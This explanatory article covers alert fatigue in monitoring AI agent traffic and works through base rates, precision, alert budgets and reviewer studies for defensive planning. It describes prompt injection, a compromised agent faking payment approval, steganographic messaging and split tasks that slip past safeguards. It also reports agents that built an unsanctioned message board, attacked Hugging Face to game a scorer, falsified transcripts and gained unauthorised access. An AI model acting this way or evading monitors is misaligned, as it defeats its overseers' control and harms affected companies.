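# Alert fatigue in monitoring messages between AI agents

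## Agents that exchange messages, and how their traffic is monitored

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts, most of them false, that they pay less attention and respond less. It is familiar to security staff who monitor ordinary computer networks, and it can also affect people who monitor AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a database search or a bank transfer, and by exchanging messages with people, programs or other agents. A large fleet of agents may exchange millions of messages a day. Nearly all are harmless, but a few may be part of an attack. Software that flags any unusual message will flag far more harmless messages than malicious ones.

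*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact directly or by changing a shared environment. The shared environment matters for monitoring because agents can communicate through it without a messaging system, for example by leaving notes in a common database. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that used a database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work while writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

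### One task and the records it leaves

At a hypothetical company, an employee receives an invoice and asks an agent, the coordinator, to pay it. The coordinator can call on three other agents: a reader that opens documents, a records agent with access to the purchasing database, and a payment agent that can make bank transfers.

| Step | From | To | Content | Log entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | Coordinator | Pay this invoice if it matches our order | Message |
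| 2 | Coordinator | Reader | Extract amount, bank account and order number | Message |
| 3 | Reader | Document tool | Open the file | Tool call, result |
| 4 | Reader | Coordinator | The three details | Message |
| 5 | Coordinator | Records agent | Does the order match this amount? | Message |
| 6 | Records agent | Purchasing database | Look up the order | Tool call, result |
| 7 | Records agent | Coordinator | It matches | Message |
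| 8 | Coordinator | Payment agent | Pay this amount to this account | Message |
| 9 | Payment agent | Coordinator | Who approved the payment? | Message |
| 10 | Coordinator | Payment agent | The employee, in the first request | Message |
| 11 | Payment agent | Bank tool | Make the transfer | Tool call, result |
| 12 | Payment agent | Coordinator | Paid, with a reference number | Message |
| 13 | Coordinator | Employee | Paid | Message |

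All of this is one session, meaning the messages and tool calls that belong to one task, from the first request to the last result. It contains ten messages (eight between agents) and three tool calls, and produces sixteen log entries. An entry typically holds the time, sender, receiver, session identifier and, if the company chooses to store it, the content. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, also records the size and delay of messages and a graph of which agent called which.

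Two published standards cover most of these steps. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how an agent calls a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) governs how one agent asks another to do work. Under A2A, an agent publishes its capabilities but need not reveal its plans, tools or prompts. That suits companies whose agents deal with other companies' agents, but it means a monitor may not see what lies behind the messages. According to the paper, production use will probably require richer telemetry (automatic records of what software does) and audit trails than A2A guarantees.

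The invented company's fleet exchanges 5 million messages a day. At ten messages to a session, that makes 500,000 sessions.

### How the traffic grows

If every agent in a team of *n* reads the latest message from every other agent in each round, there are *n*(*n* − 1) readings per round, or 56 for eight agents and 9,900 for a hundred. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proves that if one leader instead consults at most *k* other agents per round, there are at most 2*k* readings per round, regardless of the team's size.

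In teams without a leader, the number of messages grows at close to the square of the number of agents. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) counted 6.1 messages per run between two coding agents and 71.3 among eight. Much of that growth came from introductions, since a larger team has more pairs to introduce. The number of messages each agent sent to each colleague fell from about three to 1.27. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that reasoning turns grew somewhat more slowly, with the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling a team multiplied the turns by about 3.3. Teams have since become very large. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem with a group of around ten thousand agents running at once, all able to message within the group.

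Each delegation adds at least a request and a reply. In the experiments in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), coding agents created an average of 6.69 helpers for easy tasks and 15.84 for hard ones. Helpers seem to rarely recruit helpers of their own, which would multiply the count at every level. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 8,058 production coding sessions and found the groups almost flat. Retries add less traffic. *Semantic Fusion* (2026) shows that when a fraction *p* of messages is lost and senders repeat them, expected volume is multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*), so losing one message in ten adds about 11%.

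Published counts of real traffic mostly measure units other than messages. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports 104 million model calls, or requests to the underlying language model, across 13.2 million sessions of one Microsoft chat product in 24 hours in July 2026. Microsoft's Deep Research agent, which works for longer without human input, made 17 million calls in eight days. It averaged 9.38 calls per user turn, compared with 2.49 in the chat product. These counts can't be read as message counts, because a model call doesn't always produce a message to another agent. In the invoice session, the employee writes one of the ten messages, and the four agents would make about twelve model calls to produce the other nine and the three tool calls. An agent working alone makes model calls without messaging any other agent.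 Still, the Microsoft figures make 5 million messages a day plausible for a large organisation.

### Three kinds of malicious exchange

An attacker can hide an instruction in the invoice that tells whatever agent reads it to report a different bank account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent that reads the invoice passes on the false account as fact, or passes on the instruction itself, and the coordinator acts on it without having opened the file. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe experiments in which such text replicated because each affected agent forwarded it to the next.

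A compromised agent can also exploit the trust of other agents. The payment agent rejects instructions from unknown senders but accepts them from the coordinator. An attacker who controls the coordinator can therefore falsely state in step 10 that the employee approved a payment that no employee has seen. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a failure of authorisation during delegation, in which one compromised agent causes others to take actions outside their permissions.

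Agents may also cooperate against their operator's wishes without an outside attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that one agent had set up an unsanctioned message board, and that roughly 1,200 agents found it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. This direct count of agent-to-agent traffic comes to close to 60 items per agent in five days, but it comes from an incident and is hardly typical of office work.

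In all three cases a single message can look ordinary. In the false bank account example, step 4 reports an account number, as it always does, step 8 requests a payment, and step 11 makes one. Someone can spot the error only by comparing the account in step 4 with the one in the purchasing database, and no single message contains both. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the same point about permissions: a company may allow an agent to read a file and to send data out, but reading the file and then sending out its contents is theft. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, who split the writing of vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

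Other exchanges look normal because the agents hide their meaning. Steganography, the concealment of a message inside ordinary-looking text, lets two agents communicate through small choices of wording. In the strongest schemes, the altered text has the same statistical distribution as ordinary text, so a reader without the key cannot tell that it contains a message.

### From event to reviewer

Monitoring starts with an event, a single recorded message or tool call. Detectors, which may be fixed rules, statistical models or language models, examine events. A signal is one detector's mark on one event. Software combines one or more signals into an alert, a notice that something needs examination. Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it, keep it for later or send it to a person. In a large organisation, that person usually works in a security operations centre, the team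 that monitors the organisation's computer systems and investigates what its security software reports.

Suppose the supplier's account in step 4 is new. One detector compares behaviour with a baseline, a statistical description of what is normal. It marks the payment as an anomaly, meaning behaviour far from the baseline, whether harmful or not. Another detector marks the amount as high. The company's software combines the two signals into one alert, and an analyst phones the supplier and learns that it has changed banks. The alert was false, and checking it took a quarter of an hour. The alert budget is the number of alerts that reviewers can handle in a day, although some studies count only false alerts.

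Anthropic followed the same process at full scale when it searched about 481 million transcripts of agent activity, after four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed these in place of a human team. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It was a one-time search of past transcripts, with no daily deadline. An earlier search had missed one of the four incidents because it left out the relevant set of transcripts, so no later detector could have found it.

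To judge a monitor, testers run it on cases whose nature they already know. Take 1,000 recorded sessions, 100 of them malicious:

| | Monitor flags the session | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious session | True positive: 80 | False negative, or miss: 20 |
| Harmless session | False positive, or false alarm: 9 | True negative: 891 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern malicious items, here 80 of 89, or about 90%. The base rate is the share of all judged items that are malicious, which is 10% in this test. Real traffic has a far lower base rate, and precision falls as the base rate falls, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

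### What "infeasible" can mean

People who agree that finding malicious exchanges among millions of messages a day is infeasible may mean quite different things by that.

People cannot read every message that agents exchange. At ten seconds per message, reading all of the invented company's messages would take about 1,700 people eight hours without a break.

People may be unable to examine every anomaly, depending on how many there are. If one session in a hundred departs from the baseline, a system with 500,000 sessions a day produces 5,000 anomalies daily. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about a hundred analysts, and few companies would pay for that many.

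It may also mean that no method finds most attacks within an alert budget. This is by far the strongest of the three claims, and the other two do not establish it, because software can close, merge or rank alerts before anyone sees them. Anthropic, for example, searched 9.2 million transcripts without having an analyst read them all. But the search's success does not refute the claim, because finding four known incidents again is little evidence of how many unknown ones a search would miss.

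Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the most sweeping case for pessimism, arguing that security in multi-agent systems is non-compositional. Agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe whole, so checking them one at a time proves little. Agents that respond to timers or outside events can carry a dormant instruction that appears in no conversation until something triggers it. A corrupted entry in persistent memory can carry over into later tasks. They add that some coordination may be indistinguishable from harmless interaction, even to an observer who sees every message. If so, neither more reviewers nor a larger alert budget would help.

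Wang and colleagues, who approach the problem as one of reliability, reach a related conclusion. Detectors built for ordinary computer logs look for abnormal patterns, but an agent can follow a badly mistaken plan while every log entry looks normal. Most of the failures in their survey are accidents, such as floods of redundant messages or agents that endlessly delegate the same task. These accidents are also relevant to alert fatigue, because a flood of messages is an obvious anomaly but usually not an attack.

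This only partly supports the strongest claim. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe threats that are possible in principle but not yet widely observed, and leave the formal treatment of undetectable threats to later work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not need perfect concealment. Once METR had the board's contents, it could sort their messages by subject from the text. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a more practical worry for anyone who relies on logs.

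Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn against relying on detection alone. They want limits on permissions, resources and shared state that cap the damage even when nobody recognises the attack. For example, the invented company could restrict a payment agent to transferring money only to accounts already in the purchasing database, regardless of the coordinator's instructions.

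## Estimating how many alerts a monitor will raise

Before switching on a monitor, a company can estimate its daily alerts from the number of items it will judge each day, the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. Testers can measure the recall and false-positive rate on recorded traffic. The base rate is much harder to measure, and it largely determines how many of the alerts are real.

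### The precision formula

Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* messages, *Nb* are malicious, and the monitor flags *Nbr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 50 of the invented company's 5 million daily messages are malicious, a base rate of 1 in 100,000, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day, the monitor flags 47.5 malicious messages and about 50,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 1,050 is real. The monitor in the earlier test of 1,000 sessions had the same false-positive rate, but its precision was about 90% because a tenth of the sessions were malicious. On the company's traffic, about one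 in 1,250 of its alerts would be real.

Working in odds gives the same result and shows how strong the evidence from an alert is. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a given message is malicious are 1 to 99,999. An alert multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, here 95, giving 95 to 99,999, which is again a probability of about one in 1,050. So the alert is quite strong evidence that the message is malicious, but the message is still very probably harmless.

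Perfect recall would add only 2.5 true alerts a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 25,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to 47.5 a day, which means a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, with the same traffic and monitor.

| Base rate | Malicious messages a day | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | False-positive rate at which half are real |
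|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 49,950 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 47.5 | 50,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 105,000 |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 4.75 | 50,000 | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 1.05 million |

The number of false alerts is almost the same in every row, so the company can predict the workload by running the monitor on a day of ordinary traffic and counting the alerts. It needs the base rate only to predict how many attacks reviewers will find among them.

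### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to ordinary computer logs in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it. He illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

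He then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1 million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. The figure of ten came from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave. He assumed the rate of two intrusions a day, which he thought reasonable in the absence of good data. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 2 in 100,000, twice that of the invented agent fleet.

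Axelsson calculated that 66% of alarms would be real with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With 70% recall, about 58% would still be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation's single security officer would receive 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected that anyone would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was so rarely real. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who operate power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

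He concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions. In published tests, anomaly detectors had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high. The best signature-based systems, which search for known patterns of particular attacks, came close to the standard he required, though nobody knew whether they would do as well outside the tests. He added that proving intrusion detection could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving that it could.

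### Why high accuracy says little

Accuracy is the share of all items that a monitor judges correctly, and it can be misleading when attacks are rare. The invented company's monitor has an accuracy of 99%, but a monitor that never raises an alert would have an accuracy of 99.999%, because it would be right about 4,999,950 of the 5 million messages. The rate of attacks among unflagged messages can also make a monitor look better than it is. That rate is about one in 2 million with the company's monitor, but it would be only one in 100,000 without any monitor.

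Tests of agent monitors often hide the problem of alert fatigue because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that examine agents' activity, mostly their tool calls. In test sets that mixed harmless and harmful items, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the items, and no evaluation varied that share.

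They also tested detectors and calculated their precision for a fleet in which 2% of sessions are attacks. One statistical model used the choice of tools along with features such as session length. It scored 0.879 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless session (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). At the threshold they had fixed in training, it flagged about 203 of every 1,000 sessions, with 12.2 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6%. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, precision would fall to 0.4%. The sessions were synthetic records of agents using tools, so the error rates may differ for messages between agents, but a low base rate would still reduce precision.

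Other work on agents and language models shows the same drop. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers failed tasks rather than attacks. In its tests, 144 of 165 runs were failures and precision stayed between 97% and 99%. By the paper's calculation, a detector with a recall of 63.2% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) examines language models that look for hidden intentions, such as manipulation, in other models' answers. Their precision was also high only when the base rate was high, and GPT-4.1's had collapsed by the time the rate fell to 5%.

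Correcting for the base rate helps only if the assumed rate is realistic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions, corrects for it but assumes that 8% of cases are malicious. At that rate, the invented company's monitor would have a precision of 89%, compared with about 0.1% on its actual traffic.

A single false-positive rate can also hide large differences between kinds of harmless traffic. The statistical model that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Anyone comparing two products by their false-positive rates needs to know what harmless traffic each vendor tested on.

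*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, recommends reporting recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, because accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items is a poor measure of either kind of error. Proving that a false-positive rate is low enough takes a lot of data. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would give the invented company 20,000 false alerts a day. A tester would need about 315,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 105,000.

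### Judging messages or whole sessions

A monitor can wait until a task is finished and judge the whole session as one item. Many tasks take more messages than the ten in the invoice payment, so from here on the example assumes an average of 50 per session, which makes 100,000 sessions a day instead of 500,000. If the 50 malicious messages belong to ten of those sessions, and the monitor judges sessions with the same 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate, it raises about 1,000 false alerts and 9.5 true ones a day, so about one alert in 106 is real.

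False alerts fall by a factor of 50 because there are 50 times fewer items to judge. True alerts fall only by a factor of five because each malicious session contains five malicious messages. Precision therefore improves tenfold. Sessions also contain evidence that single messages lack, such as the two conflicting bank accounts in the invoice example.

These figures assume that the error rates stay the same, but the rates change if the company simply groups its message alerts by session. Suppose it flags a session whenever the old monitor flags any of its 50 messages. If false alarms occur independently across messages, a harmless session has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of containing at least one. The company would receive about 39,500 false alerts for ten true ones, a worse ratio than before. The tenfold gain requires a detector that judges the session as a whole.

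Grouping may not save much reading either. A thousand flagged sessions contain 50,000 messages, as many as the first monitor flagged individually. Reviewers save time if the alert shows them which part of the session is relevant, or if they would have had to read the surrounding messages anyway.

A monitor that judges only finished sessions also cannot prevent harm during them. In the invoice session, the money has gone by the last message. Abbasi and colleagues state that their recall figures count hijacked sessions found afterwards rather than actions prevented. The company could rescore each session after every message and stop a payment in time, but each new score is another chance of a false alarm.

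Attacks that extend over several sessions are harder still. One session might store a false bank account number in an agent's long-term memory, and another might pay an invoice to that account a week later. The first session contains no payment, and the second follows what looks like a stored company record. A monitor would have to connect the two, for example by judging everything that one agent does in a month, which would mean waiting even longer. Axelsson left the same problem open for computer logs. He treated ten records as one event for simplicity, but thought that different attacks and detectors would need units of different lengths.

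### Adding more detectors

Most companies would run several detectors, each looking for a different kind of attack. If any of them can raise an alert, their false alarms add up. If twenty detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless messages and err independently, the probability that at least one flags a given harmless message is 1 − 0.999^20, or just under 2%. The invented company would receive about 99,000 false alerts a day, twice as many as from its single monitor, even though each detector has a tenth of that monitor's false-positive rate. To keep the combined rate at 1 in 105,000, each of the twenty would need a rate of about 1 in 2.1 million.

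Real detectors are unlikely to err independently. The same odd but harmless message, perhaps a very long one in an unusual format, may set off several at once. If all twenty flagged the same messages, the combined rate would stay at 0.1%. The true combined rate is between 0.1% and 2%, and the company can find it only by running the detectors together on its own traffic.

The monitor could instead require two detectors to agree before it alerts anyone. If the detectors' errors were independent, only about 940 false alerts a day would remain. But the rule misses any attack that only one detector recognises, which loses much of the benefit of having specialised detectors. It also removes fewer false alerts when errors overlap, because two detectors then flag the same harmless messages.

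### Measured base rates

Axelsson had to assume his base rate and asked for measurements. Researchers have since measured some base rates relevant to AI agents, mostly on websites and one social network, where outsiders can publish text for agents to read.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. The researchers used 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages. Two reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other texts that only discussed such phrases. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

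That is close to the invented company's base rate, but few of these instructions resemble the attacks in the invoice example. Site operators had put 80.6% of them on their own websites. When Khodayari and colleagues added finds from two other sources, for a total of 15,387, the largest group consisted of instructions to produce garbage such as random numbers. Thousands more were defensive, such as those forbidding the reuse of personal information or asking any AI system to reveal itself by including a certain word in its reply. Only 13 instructions, on ten pages, tried to extract secrets. If those alone count as malicious, the search found at most one such page in 120 million. The choice of definition changes the measured base rate by a factor of about a thousand. The true rates are higher by an unknown amount, because the search could find only wordings on its list.

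Google described a similar search in April 2026. Most of the first matches were harmless, many of them research papers and educational articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model and then human reviewers to sort them. It published no total, but reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The same increase would raise the invented company's malicious messages from 50 to 66 a day, and about one alert in 800 would be real.

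Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides real messages between agents, although people can also post through agents' accounts. Four studies estimated how much of its content is malicious, using quite different methods. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) counted posts that matched any of eleven text patterns typical of prompt injection. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify posts, and a security expert then reviewed those the model marked as malicious. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched for patterns of seven kinds of attack, including social engineering and anti-human rhetoric. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) started from 44,376 hand-labelled posts and gave every other item the label of the group it most resembled.

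| Study | Items | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | Pages with planted instructions, for any purpose | 1 in 124,000 |
| Gautam and colleagues | 2.6 million Moltbook posts | Matches with prompt-injection patterns | 0.35%, or 1 in 283 |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 Moltbook posts | Scams, theft of credentials, destructive commands and similar | 1.48%, or 1 in 68 |
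| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 Moltbook posts and comments | Matches with attack patterns | About 4%, or 1 in 25 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million Moltbook posts and comments | Items closest to posts labelled malicious | 7.2%, or 1 in 14 |

The Moltbook figures differ by a factor of 20, partly because they cover different periods. Zhang and colleagues studied the first nine days, when the attack rate was 20% on the second day and then settled at about 4%. Differences in definitions and methods probably matter more. The figure from 10a Labs is perhaps the most useful for estimating explicit attacks, since an expert checked the posts behind it. The method could still miss attacks that the language model had classed as something else. 10a Labs also considered 18.28% of posts harmful in a wider sense that includes insults and manipulative rhetoric.

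With a base rate of 1.48%, the invented company's monitor would have a precision of about 59%, so the base-rate argument is weak on Moltbook, where attacks are common. A company's internal agents work in a more controlled setting, and the little evidence from inside companies suggests far lower rates. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. Even if every moderate alert had been real, fewer than one session in 10,000 would have been affected. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents. Both companies were looking for misbehaviour by their own agents, and neither figure includes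 what the search missed. Still, the running example, with one malicious session in 10,000, seems to overstate how common attacks are, and so somewhat overstates the monitor's precision.

An average also hides sudden outbreaks. The unsanctioned message board that METR investigated received more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or about 14,000 a day. If a similar outbreak occurred in the invented fleet and the monitor flagged 95% of the outbreak's messages, about one alert in five would be real. The total number of alerts would rise by only a quarter, so reviewers who were already ignoring most alerts could easily miss the outbreak.

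### Limits of the base-rate argument

The formula gives the precision of one detector with known error rates. It shows that a 1% false-positive rate is far too high for the invented company's messages, but not that a rate of 1 in 105,000 is unachievable. The phrase list that Khodayari and colleagues used wrongly matched 10,674 of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 1 in 112,000, and nearly half of the pages it matched did contain planted instructions. OpenAI's monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day across tens of millions of sessions, so its false-positive rate at that level must have been below 1 in 10,000.

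It is unclear how many attacks such selective detectors miss. An attacker can evade a phrase list by choosing other words. OpenAI said its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, but employees may overlook the same subtle cases as the monitor. A company may reasonably accept lower recall for fewer false alarms. With a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 200,000, the invented company would receive 25 true and 25 false alerts a day. It would miss half the malicious messages, but two or three reviewers could examine every alert. In practice, a company may set its threshold by the number of alerts its reviewers can handle.

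If messages are hidden by perfect steganography, a detector that reads only the text must flag hidden and ordinary messages at the same rate, so *r* equals *f* and precision equals the base rate at any threshold. To do better, a detector needs other evidence, such as what the agents did afterwards.

The calculation also treats each message separately, so it overstates how hard a persistent attacker is to find. Suppose the invented company has 5,000 agents that each send 1,000 messages a day, and one compromised agent sends all 50 malicious messages. Each day, the monitor wrongly flags about ten messages from each harmless agent and flags about 57 from the compromised one (47.5 malicious and 9.5 harmless). If the company examines only agents with at least 30 flags in a day, it will almost certainly find the compromised one. If the monitor's errors were independent, the company would wrongly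 examine a harmless agent less than once in two years. In reality, an agent with an unusual job may get many false flags every day, so the company would have to compare each agent's flag count with its own past counts.

Malicious activity on public platforms tends to repeat itself. Ten authors produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious items that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted on Moltbook. When Zhang and colleagues scanned the network for leaked credentials and similar security problems, one agent accounted for more than 8,000 of the 25,376 matches. They also found one operation that posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. Counting posts per agent can miss this kind of repetition because it is spread over many accounts, but a monitor can still count identical texts.

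*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes a related approach to ordinary computer systems. It argues that acting on every signal is expensive because hackers are such a small proportion of users, but that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, under which the operator does not act on every signal immediately. Waiting allows further signals about the same user to strengthen the case, but it also gives a real attacker more time to do damage. It is therefore a poor response to an attack that needs only one message, such as a false approval that causes the payment agent to transfer money immediately.

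## How many alerts people can review

The invented company's first monitor flags about 50,000 messages a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts. The monitor that judges whole sessions raises about 1,000 alerts a day, which would still take about 21 shifts to review.

These figures depend heavily on the time spent per alert, and published times vary because they measure different work. Volunteers in an experiment described below took 15 to 21 seconds to decide whether a prepared alarm deserved a second look. A full investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, according to a survey of 250 IT and security professionals described in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026). The research firm ViB ran the survey for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. Reviewing 50,000 alerts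 would take about 35 shifts at 20 seconds each and about 7,800 shifts at 75 minutes each. Ten minutes is enough for a short check, in which an analyst opens the session, reads the relevant messages and looks up an account or an approval.

### Setting an alert budget

A company can work out its alert budget from the time its analysts have. Let *T* be the minutes they can spend on alerts in a day, *t* the minutes for a first check, *e* the share of alerts that they escalate to a full investigation, and *I* the minutes an investigation takes. The budget is then

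alerts per day = *T* / (*t* + *eI*)

Suppose the invented company has six analysts on duty each day, each with seven hours left after breaks and handovers. That gives 2,520 minutes, enough for 252 ten-minute checks if no alert needs more. If one alert in ten also needs a 75-minute investigation, the average alert takes 17.5 minutes and the team can review only 144 a day. A real incident takes much longer than 75 minutes. If one occupies two analysts for a day, the other four can review only 96 alerts.

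With a budget of 144 alerts, the monitor can flag about one message in 35,000, or one session in 700. It now flags about one in 100 of either, so the company would have to cut its message alerts by a factor of about 350, but its session alerts by a factor of only seven.

The company should also plan for fewer alerts than its analysts could handle on an average day, because alerts arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles alerts that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. If alerts fill a share *ρ* of the reviewer's time, the average wait before a review starts is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average review time. With ten-minute reviews, the average wait is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and more than three hours at 95%. The longer wait could make it too late to stop a suspicious payment.

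Security teams that monitor ordinary computer systems often receive far more alerts than they can read. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some, in centres with fewer than 20 analysts, received more than 100,000. Even 20 analysts each working eight hours every day would have less than six seconds per alert. Most of these alerts were signals from single tools, which other software combines before an analyst looks at them.

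In the Prophet Security survey, 74% of organisations received more than 50 alerts a day and over a quarter received more than 500. Investigating 500 alerts for 75 minutes each would take 78 shifts, so many of these organisations cannot fully investigate every alert. Respondents said they left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. The 60% figure doesn't show how often ignored alerts matter, because an organisation needs only one such case in its history to answer yes. Prophet Security also benefits commercially if companies believe they ignore too many alerts.

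### An experiment with false alarms

False alarms can cause missed attacks by using up reviewers' time. Reviewers may also learn to distrust the alarms, or overlook a real attack because they rarely see one. Hiring more analysts relieves the shortage of time but does little about the other two problems.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested reviewers who had enough time. The study recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, partly from computer security courses, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Participants played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. A written guide helped them recognise harmless explanations, such as a VPN, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else. Half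 the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 86% (43 of 50) were false for the other 26. Nobody told either group how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were correct.

| | Half of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms that participants escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms that participants escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
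| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in recall was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm. Each participant in the second group saw only seven real alarms, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

Precision dropped significantly, from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second, because the second group had many more false alarms to review. This is the base-rate effect again, with people as the detectors. The drop does not mean that the second group judged alarms worse, since the mean scores imply that participants escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and about 23% in the second.

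The extra time is harder to interpret. Participants may have checked more carefully because they trusted the alarms less, or they may have seen too few real ones to learn what an attack looked like. False alarms may also take longer to judge than real ones, in which case the second group would have been slower without any change in behaviour. Layman and Roden did not compare the time spent on each type.

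One participant in the second group reported escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat. Some of the professionals whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed described the same habit, especially at firms that monitor other companies' systems and fear looking incompetent if they stay silent. The second group escalated nearly 30% of its alarms, although only 14% were real. If the invented company's analysts escalated 30% of their alerts, the number they could review would fall from 144 a day to 77.

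### Distrust and rarity

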